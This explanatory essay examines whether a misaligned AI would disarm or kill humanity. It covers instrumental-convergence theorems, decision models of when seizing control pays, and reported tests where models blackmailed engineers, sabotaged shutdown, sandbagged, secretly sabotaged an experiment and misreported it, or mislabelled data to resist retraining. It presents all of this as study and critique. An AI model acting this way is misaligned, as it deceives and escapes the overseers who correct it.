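# Would a misaligned AI need people, and would conflict with it end in humanity's disarmament?

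## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to outdo people at almost all intellectual work, and some of them fear that such a machine would kill everyone if its goals differed from ours. Short summaries of this argument tend to leave out the steps between the machine's goals and the deaths. A fuller version has six steps and addresses whether the machine would still need people, whether people could still hurt it, and what it would do about them if they could.

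1. An AI has goals that people do not share, and power would help it reach them.
2. It can do without people. Machines under its control can supply its electricity, repair its hardware and build more of it.
3. People can still stop it or harm it. They might cut its power, bomb its data centres or build a second powerful AI that competes with it.
4. No promise from people removes that danger, because they could change their minds later and cannot rule that out in advance.
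5. So the AI would take away people's ability to resist.
6. If people fight back, or if killing them is the cheapest way to disarm them, the AI would kill them.

Steps 2 and 3 have to hold at the same time. An AI that still relied on human engineers and power-plant workers would lose something by crushing them, and an AI that nobody could damage would gain little by disarming anyone. So the argument concerns a period when people are no longer useful to the AI but are still dangerous to it. Step 6 has two conditions, so a person could accept the first five steps and still expect everyone to survive.

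All six steps also assume that somebody has built an AI of this kind. Whether anyone will is a separate dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out, premise by premise, a well-known argument about it by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070, powerful goal-directed AI will be possible and affordable to build, and people will have strong incentives to build it. He also argues that getting its goals right will be much harder than building a version with the wrong goals that still looks attractive to use. Some of those faulty systems, on his account, will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has no power left, which will be an existential catastrophe. The six steps start roughly at Carlsmith's fourth premise and go into more detail about how people would lose their power and whether they would survive.

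### Goals, misalignment and takeover

An AI can be said to have goals without having feelings. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which calculates where each possible move could lead and picks moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. In that sense it aims at checkmate, though it has no desires of the human kind. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. For a chess program, checkmate is the final goal and keeping the queen is a means. Step 1 rests on the claim, known as instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources.

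A misaligned AI is one that acts on goals its developers did not intend and people would not endorse. The definitions that Thorstad collects differ slightly. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call an AI misaligned when its goals are undesirable from a human point of view, while Carlsmith defines misalignment as unintended behaviour that stems from a problem with the system's objectives. Misalignment can also be trivial, as in Thorstad's example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The six steps require much more serious misalignment, in which the AI would accept people's loss of power for the sake of its goals.

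Such a gap can appear without anyone intending it. Karnofsky imagines developers who train an AI by rewarding the answers that a human judge rates highly. The judge is sometimes wrong, and on those questions an AI that has learned to answer honestly scores lower than one that has learned to give whatever answer the judge will believe. The two score equally well on all the other questions, so training favours saying what the judge will believe, although the developers wanted honesty.

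A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. An AI may not need to be superintelligent to gain power over people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky supposes an AI that matches a person working remotely from a computer. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train this AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal in number to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent hardware to run more copies.

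Takeover means AI gaining effectively all power without people's consent, whether or not anyone is killed. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power, from other ways people might lose it. For example, a small group might use AI to rule everyone else, or AI might make the world too complex for people to understand or steer.

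### Four different outcomes

Discussions of AI risk often run together outcomes that differ a great deal for the people living through them.

- Loss of control: people can no longer correct an AI or switch it off. Suppose an AI copies itself onto rented servers that its developers cannot find. They have lost control of it, but governments still run their armies and power grids, and they may yet hunt it down.
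- Disarmament: people lose the ability to stop, damage or replace the AI. They might go on living in their homes, with farms and hospitals working, while the AI holds the military networks, the power stations and every factory that can make advanced chips. The chip factories belong on that list because people who still had them could build a rival.
- Mass death: billions of people die and some survive. An engineered pandemic that killed nine people in ten would be an example.
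- Extinction: nobody is left. This could happen without an attack, for instance if the AI's industry made the Earth too hot to live on.

These outcomes need not come in that order, or together. An AI could start a pandemic but fail to take over, leaving the survivors in charge. It could also disarm everyone without killing anyone. Some of the best-known writing uses a single word for several of these outcomes. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", which includes both extinction and a disarmed humanity that survives. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates the outcomes more carefully. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over, then considers what fraction of people would die, and treats literal extinction as a further question.

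### Why intelligence need not bring good goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. If this is right, we can't reject step 1 by assuming that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also be wise enough not to. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, whatever those ends are. A superb planner might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths, and even with the claim that anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, because a machine could be excellent at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. Bostrom allows some minor exceptions. For example, a very simple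 system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

This thesis is about what is possible, not how likely it is. Bostrom separately judges that a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi is probably technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney draws the modest practical lesson that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, whether that is human welfare or an aversion to power.

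*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that intelligence evolved in living things, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so intelligence comes with values already in it. It therefore calls the paperclip scenario, in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips, highly unrealistic. Even if this is right about organisms, it leaves open whose flourishing an artificial system's values would serve. An AI whose intelligence came with a concern for its own survival would fit step 1 rather well.

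### Where the steps come from

Much of step 1 goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted those tendencies. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games once it is unplugged, so if it cares only about chess, it has a reason to prevent the unplugging. It also has a reason to grab computing power and energy, and no reason to care who gets hurt.

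Bostrom turned these observations into the general thesis of instrumental convergence, and noted that an AI computing digits of pi would have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself. A footnote to that passage contains an early form of steps 3 and 5: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, added a claim about timing that Bostrom named the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and behaves better as it gets smarter, but once it is strong enough it acts on its own goals without warning.

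The idea of a rival AI is central to Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*. Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares wrote that people alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but that people who have just built one could build another, which might be a real problem for the first. He took this as one reason to expect an indifferent AI to kill people rather than leave them alone.

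Yudkowsky and Soares then made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's thesis, as Kraus (2025) reports it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The page *Instrumental Convergence* in the book's online supplement comes closest to the six steps. The AI it describes acts out of indifference, not malice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to avoid suspicion, hide copies of itself, and build up factories and supply chains entirely under its own control. It would then remove "the humans' ability to bother it", for instance by preventing them from detonating nuclear weapons near its infrastructure, and permanently end their ability to build competing AIs. "The AI" could also be several systems, since Yudkowsky and Soares say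 that a coalition of superintelligences that had agreed to share the available resources would have the same reason to keep newcomers out.

Step 4 draws on a different source, the study of war. Scholars of war say there is a "commitment problem" when a deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. In the six-step argument, humanity is that side.

### The dispute of September 2026

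The argument had a small audience until September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two colleagues who still worked there publicly backed the claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team lead, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that senior employees tended to be more worried.

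Critics called it marketing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and they argued that talk of a world-ending product raises a company's valuation and invites regulation that protects it from smaller competitors. Coxon told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), about leaving two months before any equity would have vested. That is a fair answer for Coxon, but it does not cover Hubinger and Marks, who had stayed.

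The computer scientist Cal Newport objected on other grounds, disputing what the six steps assume. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the danger lies in a narrow class of systems that run for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools, and that AI companies could stop developing them while losing almost no revenue.

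The public argument also mixed up different outcomes. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, expected people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently unless alignment became more robust. "If that happens then most people could die," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. His forecast is firm about losing control, is much more tentative about deaths, and stops short of extinction. The same article set Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction beside a 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, and to others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. So Hinton and Amodei may not be estimating the same event, and Hinton has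 called all such figures wild guesses.

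## Would an AI with almost any goal want power over people?

Nobody can list in advance the goals a misaligned AI might have. Step 1 therefore depends on the claim that nearly any goal would give an AI an interest in power, and the later steps depend on that interest being strong enough to act on. Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the first claim informally, and later authors turned their argument into theorems. Whether the interest would be strong enough is much less settled.

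### The argument in words

Omohundro (2016) writes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why a chess robot should resist being unplugged and could explain it to friends, but that some people at lectures stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

Bostrom generalised this reasoning beyond chess. He argued that some things would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI could pursue these without enjoying them. Omohundro called them "drives", but Bostrom finds the word unhelpful, because people have good reason to fill out their tax returns even though they have no drive to do it.

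Survival helps an agent because it can then keep working toward its goal. Keeping its goals helps for a similar reason, since an agent is more likely to serve its present goals in the future if it still has them. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping its goals matters even more than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one machine breaks, as long as some copy still has the same goal. On this view, an AI has as much reason to avoid being retrained as to avoid being shut down.

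An agent might sometimes have reason to change its final goals. For example, it might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify the change, so that they would offer it better deals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Southan, Ward and Semler, goes further and argues that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

People come into the argument both as resources and as threats, and researchers have built a formal model of each.

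### Could an indifferent AI leave people alone?

The physicist Frank Tipler had suggested that an AI that cares nothing about people would ignore them, because resources are abundant enough for everyone. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model for testing such claims.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or yield new ones. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

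U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score stays the same whatever happens there. Suppose people live in such a region.

The main theorem concerns actions that yield more resources than they use, such as building a solar panel that returns more energy than it took to make. Suppose such actions are possible in the people's region, and the surplus would let the agent score higher in the other regions than it could without it. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the people's region. To see why, let u be the best score the agent can get from the other regions without outside resources. A plan that takes nothing from people scores at most u in those regions, while a plan that uses the surplus scores more than u. The people's region adds the same fixed amount either way, so a plan that takes nothing can't be optimal.

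This holds even if the agent cares a little about people. If its scores for the best and worst possible states of their region differ by Δu, it still takes resources whenever doing so gains it more than Δu elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorem with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to flip another bit. Suppose there are two regions of four bits. The agent cares only about the first, which reads 0000. People live in the second, which reads 0110. The agent's best plan is to destroy all four bits in the people's region and use the energy to turn 0000 into 1111. If the agent also wanted 1s in the people's region, it would still flip or destroy the zeros in 0110, even if people preferred the original pattern.

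In the real world, each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and an average square metre holds about ten times that much energy in plants and other living matter. The asteroid belt may offer more sunlight, but an agent can collect energy in both places, so Tipler's point about abundance offers little reassurance. The agent would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. Similarly, the agent in the model trades with people only while trade gets it more than force would.

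However, the theorem guarantees only that the best plan takes something, and one solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy it. The agent in the toy universe takes nearly everything because each extra bit is worth as much to it as the last, and because nobody defends the bits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is a perfect maximiser outside its own universe, and that they can represent the agent's destruction only crudely. The model therefore barely includes human resistance, which steps 3 to 5 depend on.

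### Why shutdown closes options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask whether avoiding shutdown would be best for an agent under most goals. They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives a number to every state the agent can be in. They study ideal agents, which always take the best available action for their reward function.

A small decision tree, simpler than the one in the paper, shows how the argument works.

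```
start ──┬── shut down ──── OFF
        │
        └── stay on ───┬── A
                       ├── B
                       └── C
```

The agent chooses whether to stay on, and if it does, it picks A, B or C. Whichever outcome it reaches lasts forever. Suppose it cares only about its long-run average reward, so nothing it passes through on the way matters.

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, one each. In six of them, OFF gets the 4 and the agent prefers shutdown. In the other 18, the agent stays on and goes to whichever outcome has the 4. If staying on could lead to 99 outcomes instead of three, shutdown would be best in one case out of 100.

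This kind of counting is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" goals. They take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states. If the options on one side include a relabelled copy of the options on the other, then at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger side as favour the smaller. They also define power so that it can be measured: the power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. In symbols, with γ for how much the agent values later rewards,

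Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, OFF has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The point where the agent can still choose A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

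In their most vivid example, they keep the rules of Pac-Man but let the scoring vary, so an agent could earn points for anything. Under most scoring rules, the agent still does best by avoiding the ghosts, because dying leaves it stuck on a single "game over" screen, while surviving lets it reach thousands of other situations.

The argument so far concerns only shutdown, and it takes another step to conclude that an AI would want power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower others. Their proofs also cover only ideal agents in finite worlds that the agents can observe completely.

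### Useful is not the same as worth taking

The arguments so far support the claim that power is useful for most goals, but the six steps need the stronger claim that an AI would in fact take power from people. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom's thesis moves from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, with the word "implying". A billion dollars would help Gallow reach many goals, but Gallow won't try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time and the attempt might fail. Or suppose an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop advanced technology or hoard resources would only delay the milk.

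The natural reply is that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about what the AI wants. That seems only partly right, because drawbacks also include using time and materials that the agent could have spent on its goal, and a more capable agent needs less of both to get the same result. But the milk example still holds, since power adds little when a goal is quick and easy to complete.

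Gallow then tests the thesis under assumptions that favour it, by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asking whether Sia is more likely than chance to choose some kinds of action. Gallow finds that Sia leans towards choices that leave less to luck, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later, but finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

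This appears to contradict Turner and colleagues, who find that far more goals favor survival than shutdown. Much of the difference probably comes from what each side counts. In the decision tree, shutdown is one outcome among four. Sia's desires are about entire ways the world could go, including the countless ways it could go after Sia is destroyed, and Sia might want any of these. An agent that wants to do something itself has to survive to do it, but one that wants a certain logo on the moon might be content to let someone else paint it.

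Thorstad divides the thesis more finely, into three claims: power is useful for many goals, many agents would pursue it, and they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power. The third claim is much stronger than the other two, and the argument for AI catastrophe needs it. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. For the third claim to be true of such an AI, its concern for people would have to be very weak, or some other goal would have to be strong enough to outweigh it.

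Could ordinary training produce such an AI? The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad grants that some badly specified goals may arise and escape notice, but argues that language models understand enough about morality to be much less prone to exploit them. Some AI systems have learned the wrong goals. For example, a game-playing agent that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. However, many of these cases involve very simple systems.

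The GPT-4o test is weak evidence, though. It shows that the model can identify the answer people would approve of, and a misaligned AI trained on human approval would be able to do that too. Experiments on current models bear more directly on what matters, which is how a system acts when it has the opportunity.

Thorstad has a better case against the theorems. They concern shutdown, which an AI could avoid without disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues also use "power" to mean only being well placed to reach one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it.

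A further objection is to counting outcomes at all. It replaces OFF in the decision tree with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting various sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and A, B and C are still available, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in 100 cases out of 103. By the same reasoning as before, the agent would do best to enter Dreamland under most goals. If that is right, the danger is easy to fix. If it is wrong because any sensible agent would regard all the sheep as much the same, then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what the agent wants, and so to whether it would avoid shutdown.

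Shuffling rewards has a related problem. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers are swapped, they describe a mugger. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, the great majority of shuffles describe a criminal. This doesn't show how likely the person was to become one, because people don't get their values by shuffling, and neither do AI systems. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that gives no bad incentives.

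So the theorems don't settle the main question, which depends on how training shapes goals. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes two later developments that support opposite answers. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the result from ideal agents to agents that have learned some goal compatible with their training, and argued that these too would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has warned that trained systems do not necessarily try to maximise the reward used to train them.

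Dreamland and the old lady do little to weaken Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument, which doesn't involve counting goals. They assume an agent that is indifferent, or nearly indifferent, to people and work out what it would do. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad classes their result as a power-seeking theorem, but the 2026 paper concentrates on Turner and colleagues. The weak points of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model are that it assumes this indifference and leaves out human resistance.

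*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much in general, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. Whether a fleet of ships gives an agent more power than a library of patents, for example, depends on its goal. The thesis predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that controlled everything could have both the ships and the patents. Even a sceptic should therefore worry more about such an agent. The six steps concern an AI of roughly that kind, so they rest on the most defensible part of the thesis.

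### Human intervention as a cost to any goal

Clark, who works at Eastern University in Pennsylvania, tries to avoid the dispute about random goals altogether. Let X be how much of its goal an AI could expect to achieve if people never intervened. Let v be the chance that they switch it off or change its goal, and L the loss it expects if they do. The AI can then expect to achieve

X − v × L

As long as v and L are above zero, this is less than X. Clark's answer to Gallow is that the formula doesn't include what the goal is, so the argument doesn't require picking goals at random or shuffling their rewards. An AI that needs ten years to finish something loses out if people stop it in year two, whether it is calculating pi or building a cathedral.

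Clark admits that this is close to true by definition once all the conditions are in place. The conditions do most of the work:

- The goal takes time and needs the AI to keep running. An errand that the AI can finish in a minute, or hand over to someone else, falls outside the argument.
- The goal doesn't by its nature require people to exist and do well. A goal of maximising smiles fails to protect people here, since a machine might find other ways to make smiles.
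- The AI sees no benefit in correction. An AI that is unsure what its goal should be, or expects people to catch its mistakes, might want them to keep the off switch.
- The AI can rank all its options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building AI with deliberate gaps in its preferences, so that some outcomes are neither better nor worse for it than others nor equally good, and the argument doesn't apply to such a system.

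The third condition seems the most doubtful. Today's developers correct their systems all the time, often because the systems made mistakes. A highly capable AI might conclude that it no longer needs this help. But Clark says it is contested how common such settled goals are, and that the AI's confidence in its own competence is untested.

Where the conditions hold, they show that an AI would be better off if people intervened less. They don't show what it would do about that. Clark considers four responses. It could put up with the risk. It could make itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. It could influence the people in charge, by negotiation or by something less honest. Or it could remove their ability to intervene. Compared with putting up with the risk, each of the others is worth

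q × Δ − c − p × (D − d)

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is what the AI gains if it does, and c is what it gives up by trying. The last term covers the chance p that the attempt provokes people into acting. D is what the AI then loses, and d = v × L is what it expected to lose anyway. A failed attempt at removal is especially bad for the AI, because few things are more likely to make people use the off switch.

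An AI that removed humanity would also lose the people who supply its electricity, repairs and everything else it runs on. Suppose an AI could achieve 100 units of its goal without interference, expects to lose 10 to human intervention, and would lose 30 without human workers. It can expect 90 if it tolerates people and 70, minus any losses from the fight, if it removes them. Clark notes that this protects humanity in general but not the particular people who hold the off switch. An AI could lock out a few dozen engineers and regulators and lose very little.

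The same gap exists for an AI with a kind goal. An AI that wanted people to flourish would have no reason to kill them, but it might have reason to mislead the few who could interrupt its work if its idea of flourishing didn't include people controlling their own future. In the terms of the six steps, people could then lose the ability to stop the AI even though everyone lived well, nobody was killed, and the AI wasn't obviously misaligned.

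Clark concedes to Gallow that this establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size. How large would the incentive have to be?

### When would seizing control pay?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI's choice between complying with people and seizing control. The AI earns a reward r at every step while it runs. If it complies, there is a chance p at each step that people shut it down permanently. If it seizes control, it takes a one-time penalty C, and nobody can shut it down afterward.

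The AI discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so a higher γ makes it more patient. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value at γ = 0.99 and almost nothing at γ = 0.9.

If the AI complies, its chance of still running falls by a factor of 1 − p at each step. Its expected reward is

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it seizes control, it pays C, earns nothing during the step it spends on the takeover, and then collects r forever:

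−C + γr + γ²r + … = γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, complying is worth 50.25r and seizing control is worth 99r − C. Seizing control is therefore the better option if C is less than 48.75r, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. This threshold changes quickly with the AI's patience and the risk it faces.

| Patience (γ) | Shutdown risk per step (p) | Value of complying | Value of seizing control | Seizing control pays if |
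|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25r | 99r − C | C is below 48.75r |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26r | 9r − C | C is below 3.74r |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.17r | 9r − C | never |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33r | r − C | never |

In the third row, an AI with γ = 0.9 that faces a 1% risk doesn't seize control, even though it would lose only one step's reward during the takeover. The distant future that it would protect is worth too little to it to make up for that loss. With p at 1% and no other loss, the tipping point is a γ of about 0.91. So an AI can have an interest in avoiding shutdown, as the weak claim says, and still not find it worth acting on.

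In the same model, Thorstad's scruples about bank robbery count as part of C. An AI that cares about people loses something it values when it overpowers them, and Saklakov represents a fully aligned AI as one for which that loss outweighs any possible gain. We can't tell from the model how much a real AI would care. Saklakov says that all but a vanishing minority of misaligned AIs would want to avoid shutdown, and credits this to Turner and colleagues, but their result is weaker. In the four-outcome tree above, shutdown is best for a quarter of the possible goals.

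Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The following calculation, which is not from Saklakov's paper, assumes instead that an attempt can fail and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and no penalty for trying, an attempt to seize control is worth 99r times the chance of success. That beats 50.25r only if the chance is better than about 51%. If there is also a penalty of 20r whether or not the attempt works, the AI needs a chance of about 71%.

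The chance of success an AI would need depends heavily on how likely people are to shut it down anyway. If the shutdown risk were 0.1% per step, a patient AI would need a 92% chance of success to justify an attempt that had no cost. At 10% per step, it would need only 9%, because it would have much less to lose. A policy of frequent shutdowns could therefore make an attempt with poor odds more attractive to an AI able to make one. An AI that expected its chances to improve might instead wait, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Saklakov's model leaves out waiting because it fixes both the cost of an attempt and the certainty of success.

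### Can both sides keep the peace?

People can respond to these incentives too. Saklakov adds a simple game in which people either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Each side knows what the other stands to gain. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace can last because the AI has no reason to attack and people have no reason to give up a useful machine. If the AI would gain or break even by fighting, peace isn't stable. People expect an attack, so they try to shut the AI down first, and the AI expects that and fights.

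This result is less general than it sounds, because Saklakov keeps the shutdown risk p fixed while people decide whether to trust the AI, and real trust would lower p. If people could guarantee that p was zero, complying would be worth 100r to the patient AI and seizing control at most 99r, so it would have no reason to fight. Saklakov suggests that countries might lower p by jointly monitoring off switches. But a guarantee is worth something to the AI only if people can't go back on it later, and according to step 4, they can't offer one like that. Whether some other bargain could replace such a guarantee is a question about the causes of war.

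Saklakov's AI also earns the same reward r after a takeover as before, as though it lost nothing when people stopped working for it. If we again change the model, so that the reward falls by half after a takeover, seizing control is worth at most 49.5r, against 50.25r for complying. Even a patient AI that was certain to win and would lose nothing in the fight would then do slightly better to leave people in charge.

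## Do current models seek power or resist being stopped?

Developers and outside testers have caught AI models blackmailing people, sabotaging work, cheating and breaking into computers, mostly in staged tests but sometimes on real systems. This evidence bears mainly on step 1, the claim that an AI would want power because power helps with whatever else it wants. But a model that behaves this way might instead be imitating stories about dangerous AI, misreading its instructions, or pressing on with an assigned task. None of the evidence tests step 2, because every model involved still depended on people for its hardware and electricity.

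### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic put 16 leading models from several developers into fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read sensitive information and send emails on their own. The company then either prepared to replace the model or changed its plans in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer turned against the company in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach the goal.

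In the best-known scenario, Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with a new system and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, according to Anthropic documentation that Simon Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of tested scenarios.

This looks like self-preservation as a means to a goal, which instrumental convergence predicts. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the models no harmless way to protect themselves, so we can't infer from the 96% rate how often a model would choose blackmail over an ordinary objection.

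When a model in a test uses an incriminating email to avoid being shut down, it may be following a stock plot, since models learn from enormous amounts of fiction and commentary. Anthropic came to favour this explanation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's view that the blackmail originated in internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and its claim that newer models no longer do it. If that is right, retraining can remove the behaviour. Instrumental convergence predicts that it would be harder to remove, because an AI with a long-term goal would have a reason to resist replacement whatever it had read. Good results on a famous test are only modest evidence that the motive has gone, because a newer model may recognise the test.

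The 2025 shutdown tests are harder to interpret. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that an OpenAI model working through a set of maths problems had sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down. Confusion about instructions is a serious alternative explanation. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown has to put one instruction first, and it might disable the mechanism without caring about staying on for its own sake.

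In another 2025 test, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose to avoid losing capabilities that it could use for a long-term goal. The goals that testers put in its instructions significantly influenced how deceptive it was. So a model with a strong goal can work out that keeping its abilities is useful. The test doesn't address whether ordinary training gives models such goals.

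### Newer models in staged scenarios

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company. Old messages show that it objected to an experiment it believed would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and that the project lead overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models.

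Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and did so secretly in 11. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once. The other ten models did not secretly sabotage the experiment in any of their 200 runs, although many stopped or changed it without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs.

Confusion doesn't explain the secret cases well. In one of them, Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it altered the experiment to have no effect and reported a normal run. It admitted this only after the project lead asked pointed questions. The sabotage served a goal, but that goal came largely from the scenario, which had given the model a history of objections to stay consistent with. Lynch and colleagues also refined the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1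 Pro, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking models.

Their labelling experiment comes closer to testing whether models protect their values from retraining. A model read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The model had to label Sonnet's behaviour "compliant" or "non-compliant", and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the model was told that the developer would use the "non-compliant" label to discourage such refusals in future models. In another, it was told that the developer would discourage behaviour labelled "compliant".

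With the first warning, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. With the second, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same under both warnings, so the difference must have come from what the models expected the labels to do.

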